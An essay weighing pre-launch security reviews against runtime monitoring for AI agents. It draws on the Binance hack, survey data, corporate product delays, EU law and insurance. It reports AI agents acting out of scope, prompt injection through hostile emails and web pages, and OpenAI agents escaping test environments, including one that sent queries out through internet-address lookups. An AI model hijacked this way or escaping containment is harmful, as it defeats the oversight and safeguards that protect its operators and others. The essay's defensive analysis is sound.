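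The most important weakness was probably an overly broad permission to deploy software, rather than the AI tool, because the attackers had already broken into two engineers' computers without the tool and might have reached the others in a similar way. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, calls the use of the victim's own AI the only new part of the attack. He attributes the rest to familiar problems, including reused credentials and the broad permission, and says "none of it required a model."

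A threat model of the AI tool should have included an attacker who controls an employee's computer, since companies have faced that threat for decades. The analyst would then have asked what the tool could do to colleagues' systems, and might well have found the route the attackers took on 20 October. But an analyst whose diagram showed only the AI tool would have missed the deployment permission.

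A threat model of the signing service would have been more useful. With stolen funds at the top of the attack tree, the analyst has to ask who can run a script on the service. An obvious control is to require a second person's approval, but that person would have needed to come from another team and use a separate device. Otherwise the attackers, who controlled the systems of two wallet developers, could perhaps have approved their own script.

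Binance also had nine days in which it might have noticed the intrusion. Segal points out that companies often hear about such problems late, partly because an employee who reports that a job interview may have infected a work computer has to admit to looking for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He suggests promising staff in advance that they won't be punished for reporting it, which any company that relies on later repair could do this week.

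These cases can't show how often a review prevents serious harm. OpenClaw became known because it spread so fast, and Binance because it lost so much. Nobody writes an incident report when an agent double-books a meeting room, and somebody can undo that mistake in a minute.

### Why incident counts don't settle it

A survey of ordinary companies avoids this focus on famous cases, but it has other problems. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on 202 technology and security leaders surveyed for the security company Cequence Security. The results were published in September 2026. 65% of respondents said agents had acted outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation.

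Another 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. Adding the 29% gives about 65%, so the headline figure apparently combines the two groups. If so, more than half of the companies with an out-of-scope agent stopped it in time. This is more encouraging than the headline figure alone, and it favours monitoring agents while they run.

The published results don't compare agents that had a security review with agents that didn't, so they can't show whether a review would have prevented any of these incidents. The Economist Enterprise study's finding that 98% of executives reported disruptive incidents can't show this either.

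Comparing reviewed agents with unreviewed ones could mislead if the reviewed agents were riskier to begin with. Suppose a company reviews its 100 riskiest agents and launches 100 simple ones without a review. The review cuts the number of risky agents that act out of scope from 20 to 10, and five of the simple agents act out of scope. The reviewed agents are then twice as likely as the others to act out of scope, even though the review halved their rate.

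Reviews can also change what a company notices. A company can't tell that an agent exceeded its scope until someone has defined that scope, which many companies would do during the review. A company that never defined it might honestly report no violations. Better monitoring has the same effect, because a company with good logs will find incidents that a company without them misses.

### The case for spending the money later

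A manager who prefers later repair has some strong arguments. One is that reviews go out of date. A participant in New York complained that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment", and the city's network changed more slowly than many agents do. If each month's new models, tools and instructions have a 10% chance of opening a serious gap, the chance of at least one gap after six months is

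1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47

A perfect review in February would then be of little use by August. The company might do better with a modest review before launch and another every month.

Some failures also appear only when people use the product. Reviewers can try hundreds of complaints on the refund agent, but customers will send thousands, including some that nobody on the review team would think of. Menzies and colleagues cite research on software where the parts with the most faults before release showed very few afterwards. Testers may have fixed those parts well, or customers may have used other parts more. Either way, the flaws that reviewers find may not show where customers will have trouble.

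A company might also prevent more harm by spending the money on runtime controls, which act while the agent is running. In the Cequence survey, only 32% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted.

In the refund example, an alarm that stops an attack after one day instead of ten would save £180,000, and it doesn't have to recognise the email that fooled the agent. Reviewers who spend the same money on another 300 test emails might find no new weakness.

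Runtime work also covers dangers that a launch review can't cover. According to Mascellino, 30% of agent pilots in the survey had been paused indefinitely or discontinued, and many still had their credentials and access to live systems. An attacker could use one of these agents even though it never launched, and the remedy is to revoke its access when the pilot ends.

### Choosing what to monitor

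Runtime controls still depend on somebody deciding what they should detect or block. The New York study supports this point well. Two of the defences with measured results, the sensors and the second login step, were runtime controls, and staff chose both through threat modelling. They put the sensors in parts of the network where they had little visibility. Without that analysis, the organisation could have spent the same money on more sensors for machines it already watched.

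A reference monitor, the software that allows or refuses each of an agent's actions, can enforce only the policy it is given. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes checking whether a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem. If nobody at OpenAI had considered that a web page could write to ChatGPT's memory, nobody would have written a rule against it. The threat model can also be wrong, and the monitor will then enforce a policy that contains the same mistake.

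Threat modelling can be useful even when the controls it recommends are obvious. A company may not need it to know that it should keep logs, cap payments, have a way to switch an agent off and require a second login step. But New York City Cyber Command followed the applicable security standards and still hadn't introduced a second login step on the accounts in question. Its threat modelling exercise seems to have helped staff see that this precaution was missing and persuade their leaders to act.

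The Cequence survey suggests that companies could use similar help with permissions. In it, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% applied least privilege to them, so at least 61% were confident without having done so. A monitor won't flag excessive access that its policy permits, so someone has to compare what the agent can do with what its job requires.

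This reply doesn't show that the whole review must come before launch. In New York, staff built their threat models for systems already in use, and seven participants then reassessed risks continually. Previously, the organisation had usually assessed risks only at audits and when it first approved a system. Regular reassessment is a better way to keep a review from going out of date than a longer review before launch.

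Finding and limiting the harms that nobody could reverse can't wait until after launch. For the refund agent, this means diagramming the system, restricting which accounts and cards it can reach, capping its payments, and testing the alarm and the off switch. Most of this takes only days. The retailer can look for clumsy replies and small overpayments in March, when a clerk can still correct them.

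Whether the hostile-email tests can wait until after launch depends on the other safeguards. If someone has checked that the limits hold and that the agent can't reveal one customer's records to another, the retailer might reasonably run some of these tests after launch, since it knows the most it could lose. If the only protection is the agent's own judgement about which emails to obey, the retailer should finish the tests first or launch the agent without the power to pay refunds.

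## When have companies held back a product for security, and what did it cost?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all held back software or AI models because of security or safety concerns. None of them has published a full account of the cost, but the known figures and dates give a rough idea. They held back different things:

- **Delaying training:** the company starts building its next model later. Customers lose nothing they could have used today.
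- **Delaying release:** the product is finished, or nearly so, and customers wait for it.
- **Restricting access:** chosen customers use the product while everyone else waits.

Headlines sometimes describe a delay in training as a delay in release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to the model's training, so there was no finished model to release.

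### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001, two self-spreading programs called Code Red and Nimda infected large numbers of servers running Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives to that software. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft staff in a memo that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security.

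The next month, Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features so that about 8,500 people could take security training, build threat models and search the existing code for flaws. It had planned for one month, but the work took about two. Microsoft put the cost at $100 million, roughly a third of one per cent of that year's revenue. Windows Server 2003 went on sale in April 2003, after several postponements.

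The reviewers still missed serious flaws. The Blaster worm of August 2003 exploited one that was also present in Windows Server 2003. The more lasting benefit was probably that from 2004 Microsoft required threat modelling and a final security review for most of its products.

Anderson argued a year before the halt that software sellers rush to win a market and add security later. By 2002 Microsoft had won the desktop market, so it was unlikely to lose many customers there by halting for two months. It had more to lose in the server market, where Gartner had just given buyers a reason to switch.

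### Microsoft postpones Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen on their computer. It was due on 18 June with a new range of PCs. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got an early version running and found that it kept the text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database. Malware running under the user's account could copy all of that text. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that did this.

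On 7 June, Microsoft said it would turn Recall off by default, encrypt the database and make users prove their identity before searching it. Six days later it removed Recall from the launch. Volunteer testers received it in November 2024, and the public received it in April 2025, about ten months late.

Recall isn't an AI agent, since it records what the user does and takes no actions. But a threat model should catch a flaw like this one, because malware on the user's own machine is a common threat.

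Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff on 3 May to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft announced Recall 17 days later with the database unprotected. The instruction may have made it easier to postpone the feature once the researchers had published, but it evidently didn't lead anyone at Microsoft to find the problem before they did.

The new PCs went on sale on 18 June as planned, but without the feature Microsoft had advertised most heavily. Because Microsoft could still sell the computers, the delay probably cost much less than postponing the whole launch would have.

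### OpenAI shortens its tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said it took two months to discover some dangerous capabilities. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition.

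OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain some of the reduction, because software can repeat thousands of known tests overnight. But it doesn't address the GPT-4 tester's point, because if people need two months to discover a new kind of danger, nobody can write an automated test for it in the first week.

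These tests mostly concerned misuse, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model's own behaviour. A model could pass them all and still follow instructions in a hostile email once a retailer connects it to a payment system.

A few days after the report, OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One company's rushed release could therefore lead OpenAI to relax its own requirements, though OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such change.

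Prompt injection may have delayed the release of an OpenAI agent. The Information reported in January 2025 that worries about such attacks were one reason the company hadn't yet released an agent that operates a computer. Anthropic had released a test version of one in October 2024. OpenAI launched its agent, Operator, later in January 2025 to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. Operator asked users to confirm important actions. This is the closest case here to the retailer's decision about its refund agent, but the explanation for the delay comes from unnamed sources.

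### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it to fix flaws in their products before attackers had a comparable model.

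Anthropic was worried about misuse here. Even if a customer deployed the model with perfect access controls, it would still have been dangerous if that customer wanted to attack someone.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave up sales to everyone it turned away. But the partners included some of the world's largest buyers of AI, and they would pay once the free use ran out. Restricting access therefore cost less than withholding the model completely, and the announcement also advertised the model's abilities very effectively.

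A week later, OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users only. That reduced the commercial cost of Anthropic's restriction, because customers it had refused couldn't buy an unrestricted equivalent from OpenAI. Restrictions can also fail, as Bloomberg reported within weeks that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems.

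### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in late July 2026, after agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face. It announced tighter security on 18 August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training again after another agent got out of its test environment on 20 September by sending queries to a public chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses.

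The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). These dates imply that OpenAI stopped on the day of the escape, five days before it told the public. OpenAI did not confirm that it had resumed until 23 October, when it said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

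These pauses were about the security of agents in use, even though the users were OpenAI's own researchers. The July pause shows why fixing the length of a delay in advance is a poor idea. Two weeks was enough to improve the controls but not to find the remaining gap. In September, OpenAI instead planned to resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again itself. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to need more pauses.

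The eleven-day pause may have been expensive. Kahn quotes an OpenAI manager as saying that the company had stopped all "inference" for its most capable models, meaning it had stopped running them as well as training them. Researchers who rely on those models for their work would also have lost access to them.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

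Weight theft is a security problem for the developer, and alignment is about how the model behaves. Neither is a flaw in how a customer deploys an agent, though better alignment might help that customer. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current customers lost nothing.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the pause would use up nearly half that lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to work such as alignment and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. This could set Anthropic back more than the pause, because the first group moved indefinitely.

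Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, since rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Even so, it is hard to argue from this that waiting would have hurt the share price. Anthropic could also afford to wait, since its stock market debut 11 days earlier had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

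### Six weeks or three days?

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, estimated that the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research. If its researchers spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the January run can start with them and make up most of the lost time. The 42-day delay would then postpone dangerous capabilities by only about 2.5 days, or 6% of its length.

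Anthropic also announced a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This shorter wait has a bigger effect in the same group's modelling. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

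Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a wait for every new AI model would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one. These repeated waits add up, whereas Anthropic delayed pretraining once. However, each wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both depend on the same AI Futures Project model and its assumptions.

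The two-to-three-day figure measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. It doesn't measure whether the weights will be harder to steal in January or whether the next model will be better aligned, which were the main reasons Amodei gave for the delay. But he described the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier", and it does very little to slow AI progress.

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), so almost any voluntary delay would look small to it. It does admit that the estimate is probably too low, which counts in its favour.

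### The critics and the companies' replies

Lifland thinks developers should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. On that view, an American company acting alone can't gain enough time, because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the many years safety work would need. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology will bring great benefits.

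Another objection, made by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic adds to the hurry it complains about, because its race to the front encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but says a leading company can also pull its rivals towards safer practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

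Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed, with some costly good decisions and some bad ones. The delay to pretraining supports Amodei's claim better than a general promise would, because it has a date and outsiders can see whether Anthropic keeps to it, though they can't easily see whether its security was good enough in January.

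Karpf (2026) raised a different complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September. He doubted that the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader does gain when everyone slows down, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. This is a good reason to have somebody else set the pace, but a weak objection to a delay that binds only Anthropic. Amodei himself wants governments to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases.

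### What the staff told Axios

Six days before Anthropic's announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees at both companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

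The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean anything from a few teams to a majority. But the worry fits the public record, since OpenAI's agents had already escaped from their test environments twice. Those agents ran on unreleased models, so keeping a model from the public wouldn't have prevented the escapes. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

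OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pretraining a model for security reasons. If this was the delay Amodei announced the following week, the report can't have caused it.

### What led companies to wait

| Decision | Public exposure beforehand | Leader's commitment beforehand | Main rival |
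|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft stops Windows work, 2002 | Worms infected its servers | Gates's memo | No matching halt known |
| Microsoft postpones Recall, 2024 | Researchers showed how to copy the data | Nadella's memo | No matching delay known |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 2026 | None known | General promises about safety | OpenAI restricted a similar model a week later |
| OpenAI stops training, July 2026 | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | General promises about safety | No matching pause known |
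| OpenAI stops training, September 2026 | Reports of its agents misbehaving on other organisations' sites | Altman had welcomed Amodei's call to slow down | Anthropic's delay came two months later |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | Criticism and protests, but no incident behind the decision | Amodei's September essay | OpenAI had already paused twice |

Exposure of the flaw seems to have been the strongest influence on companies' decisions to hold back a product. In four of the six cases, outsiders had already suffered from the problem or shown that it was real. A company in that position has less to gain from launching on time, because customers know about the flaw and may stay away. This pattern is less encouraging for a buyer whose supplier has a flaw that nobody has found yet.

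A strong market position reduces what a company loses by waiting, as it did for Microsoft in 2002 and probably for Anthropic in 2026. But it isn't necessary for holding back, since OpenAI stopped training while Karpf was describing it as losing to Anthropic. An incident can apparently force a company to accept a loss it wouldn't have chosen.

The effect of a leader's public promise is harder to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. The essay may have made the delay more likely, because starting the next training run on schedule in November would have embarrassed him. He may equally have written it because he already meant to slow down. Nadella's memo is a counterexample, since Recall came close to release despite it.

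There is little evidence that rivals copy one another's restraint. OpenAI published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. It proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports those proposals but no new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, as race models would predict when a single firm waits.

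These examples all come from famous companies whose decisions made the news, so quieter delays are missing. Recall is probably the most useful precedent for a retailer deciding about a refund agent, because Microsoft kept the launch date for the computers and held back only the feature that wasn't ready.

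## Can laws, customers and insurers make waiting worthwhile?

Most of the companies that held something back did so after outsiders had exposed a problem. Laws, customers and insurers can give a company a reason to wait even when nobody has exposed one. In the earlier example, a six-week review cost $900,000, but a company that bore half the loss from an incident would avoid only $600,000 of expected loss by waiting. Lawmakers, customers and insurers can close that $300,000 gap by making the company bear more of the loss or by making each week of waiting cheaper. They can also help buyers see which agents have been reviewed, so that a careful seller can charge more.

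### Official advice

CISA and its partners released their joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks into five groups:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the company sets the agent up badly, for example without separating it from more sensitive systems.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates because they require a restart.
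- **Structure:** a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others that rely on it.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or setting caused a wrong payment.

Before a company deploys an agent, the agencies want it to build a threat model, attack the agent in a sandbox, and test its plan for containing a hijacked agent. An appendix lists groundwork to do even earlier, such as replacing permanent passwords with credentials that expire when a job ends.

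The most demanding advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the retailer's refund agent, which handles customers' accounts and money. They also suggest that companies consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. The retailer, for example, might find that half its complaints come from one confusing returns page, which it could simplify.

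The guidance doesn't bind private companies, so by itself it leaves the $300,000 gap unchanged. But a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might compare its conduct with the guidance, and a customer can copy the recommendations into a contract.

The American agency NIST is working on standards that buyers might find easier to use. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on agents' security, their identity and how they work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the initiative includes work on methods for testing agents' security, and that NIST has asked for outside views on how to secure agents. Pillsbury thinks the work may influence what buyers require and how they check suppliers.

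A shared test would let a retailer compare two refund agents, which would make it easier for a careful seller to charge more. The test emails would have to change regularly, though, or sellers would tune their agents to those particular emails.

### What European law requires

Unlike advice, European law is binding, but its coverage is uneven. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, the revised Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a product causes harm, and the AI Act has special rules for high-risk uses of AI.

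| Law | Agent sold to others | Agent built for a company's own use | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes if the customer installs it, usually not if it runs on the seller's servers | Apparently not | 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Yes, including cloud services | Yes, but only for certain kinds of harm to people | 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | Yes, for listed uses such as recruitment | Yes, for the same uses | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

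The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a security review before launch. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, considering its intended and foreseeable use, its surroundings and the assets that need protection. This covers much of what goes into a threat model. They must document the assessment before putting the product on the market, show that the product meets the Act's requirements, and keep the documentation for at least ten years in case an authority asks for it.

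The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, manufacturers may not judge the risks by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. So the head of a product team couldn't sign off on a serious risk just because the launch date was close. If the available controls can't deal with the risk, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does. A refund agent, for example, might have to launch without the power to pay refunds. The guidance is non-binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

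Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A 2% chance of a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €300,000, which is enough to close the gap in the example. Authorities therefore wouldn't have to catch many offenders, as long as companies believed that somebody was checking.

### The agents that fall outside

Many agents fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Orrick, the Act generally covers software only if users get a copy to run themselves. A retailer's refund agent is therefore probably exempt if it runs entirely on its maker's servers, but it is covered if it is installed on the retailer's computers. If an installed agent needs its maker's cloud service to work, the Act covers that service too.

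Free open-source software usually doesn't count as on the market unless its maker earns money from it in some other way. OpenClaw could therefore fall outside the manufacturers' duties, despite its thousands of exposed installations. An agent that a company builds only for its own staff also seems to fall outside the Act, because the company doesn't supply it to anyone else. A retailer could easily get its refund agent in a way the Act doesn't cover.

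The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out another large exception. Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the Act unless somebody substantially modifies them later. For a few months, this could make waiting more expensive and give sellers a reason to hurry. A company that planned to launch on 1 November 2027 but spent six more weeks on tests would miss the cut-off by two days and have to meet the full requirements.

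Sellers of agents may not benefit from this exception for long, because they change their products often. According to Orrick, whether an update counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. Giving a payment tool to an agent that previously only drafted replies would probably count. But Orrick adds that modifying an older product doesn't oblige anyone to make the whole product comply.

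The Act's reporting duties have no such exception. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, regardless of when they first sold it. These warnings don't directly help a shop choose an agent, but they make it harder for a seller to keep quiet about an attack.

### The AI Act's moving deadline

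The AI Act's high-risk rules cover fewer uses, but they apply whether the agent runs in the cloud or on the customer's computers. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that issues refunds for faulty goods probably wouldn't. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to organisations that deploy AI systems as well as those that provide them. An employer can therefore have duties even if it bought its recruitment agent.

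These rules cover more than security, but they do require protection against attacks by outsiders. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that meets that Act's security requirements, and whose declaration shows this, also meets the security requirements of the AI Act. So the maker of an installed recruitment agent wouldn't need two separate security assessments.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to the dates in the table. It cites delays in finishing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Without the postponement, companies would have had to show compliance before the standards for doing so were complete.

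The postponement gives companies another reason to launch early. If a company has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system into use before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For example, it could install one recruitment agent on 1 December 2027 and sell a thousand more the next year. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

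This exemption could discourage security improvements too. Suppose a seller wants to rebuild its agent so that the part reading job applications can't reach the personnel database. That might count as a significant design change, which would end the exemption, so the seller may prefer a small patch.

Few agents will have an outside assessor under these rules. Among stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. A company selling a recruitment agent, for example, will assess its own work while still under the same pressure to launch.

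### Making the seller pay for harm

The revised Product Liability Directive directly affects how much of the loss the company bears. It treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. Sellers can't use licence terms to escape this liability, as American software companies have often done.

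The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, unless the maker proves otherwise. A company that ignored the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for injury, damage to their property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. If a hijacked refund agent sends £200,000 to a thief, the retailer can't recover the money under it. Customers whose order histories leak may have no claim either, though privacy law might help them. The directive therefore barely changes the decision about a refund agent. It should matter much more to a company selling a household assistant that could delete a family's photographs.

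### Customers who ask for proof

A large customer can demand a finished security review for any agent, including those European law doesn't cover. The customer usually starts with a security questionnaire, in which the seller describes its tests, its controls and the access the agent needs. The contract can make those answers binding, require the seller to report incidents, and set compensation.

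A seller loses less by waiting if the customer won't sign until the review is finished, but Okta's survey suggests that most buyers don't set that condition.

Promising compensation raises the seller's share of the loss from an incident, but a cap can leave the seller with almost no added incentive to wait for a review. Suppose the contract caps compensation at one year's fees, or $400,000. A review that lowers the chance of an incident by six percentage points would then save the seller $24,000 in expected compensation. If waiting costs $150,000 a week, that covers about one day. Removing the cap would strengthen the incentive, although a small seller might go bankrupt before paying.

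Questionnaires can also turn into paperwork. A seller can truthfully answer yes to "Do you carry out threat modelling?" if it once modelled a different product. A retailer would learn more by asking for:

- the version of the agent that the seller tested, and the date;
- the tools and permissions the agent had during the test;
- the number of hostile emails it received, and how many led to a payment or a leak;
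- the risks that remained, and who accepted them.

The contract could also forbid the seller to switch on a new tool until it has supplied fresh results. Sellers may object that these details would help attackers. That risk justifies sharing the details confidentially, but not withholding them from a customer that is about to hand over access to its payment system.

Buyers can also rely on a certificate or an auditor's report, but they need to check what it covers. A certificate under ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, shows that a company has a system for managing information security, but not that a particular agent withstands hostile emails. A SOC 2 report, common among American cloud companies, gives an auditor's opinion on the controls that protect a service, but the auditor may have finished before the agent existed.

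Certificates save time. If 200 customers each send a questionnaire that takes six hours to answer, the seller's security team spends 1,200 hours on them, or about 30 working weeks for one person. The team could have spent that time attacking the agent to find its weaknesses. A certificate based on realistic tests could replace most of these questionnaires. It would also help with a problem in Tsoy's market model, which is how customers can share the cost of testing.

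### What insurers will cover

Ordinary insurance makes waiting less attractive. The company in the example would lose $10 million in an incident. If an insurer paid $8 million of that, the company would lose $2 million, and the six-week review would reduce its expected losses by only $120,000. The insurer could restore the incentive by charging $480,000 less for a reviewed agent, which is the amount it expects the review to save in claims. The company's total gain from the review would then be $600,000 again.

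Such a discount can't close the original gap, however, because the other $10 million of the loss falls on customers and strangers. The insurer has no reason to count that loss unless the law makes the company pay for it.

Many insurers are moving towards excluding AI risks from cover instead of pricing them. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three exclusions, the broadest of which removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.

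According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which includes the model in a refund agent. Verisk's descriptions of the exclusions don't mention an exception for companies that have reviewed their AI.

An exclusion makes the company bear more of the loss, even if the insurer knows nothing about the company's security. That gives careless companies a reason to take more care, but careful ones can't insure the risk that remains after a good review. An exclusion in a general liability policy may have little effect on a refund agent, because these policies mainly concern injuries and damage. A retailer worried about stolen refunds would normally look to a crime or cyber policy.

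The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance and for insurance against professional mistakes. Insurance Journal reports that it excludes claims over the use or development of AI, and even over the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. Directors' insurance pays for claims against individual executives, so an executive who loses that protection has a personal reason to ask whether the review is finished. That could partly offset the incentive of a bonus for launching on time.

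It isn't clear how many companies face these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's wording, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would cover AI for an extra premium. The trade report *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* is more definite. It reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions.

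The law firm Fenwick compares this with the history of cyber insurance. At first, traditional policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them. Insurers then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. If insurers do the same for AI, a separate AI policy would be a natural place to require a threat model or offer a discount for one.

Insurers would need to know how much a review lowers the risk, and they won't learn much about that from existing lawsuits. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. The largest categories it mentions are patents (11.9%), copyright (11.2%), and personal harms such as misuse of data (10.2%), and only the last has much to do with the security of agents.

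### Do common rules punish careful companies?

One objection to legal requirements is that they slow down careful companies while careless ones carry on. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties gives this objection some support. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. A company that had held back a recruitment agent to prepare for August had accepted a delay that a less diligent competitor avoided. The Commission had proposed the postponement the previous November, but it would have been foolish to rely on the proposal when lawmakers might still have rejected it.

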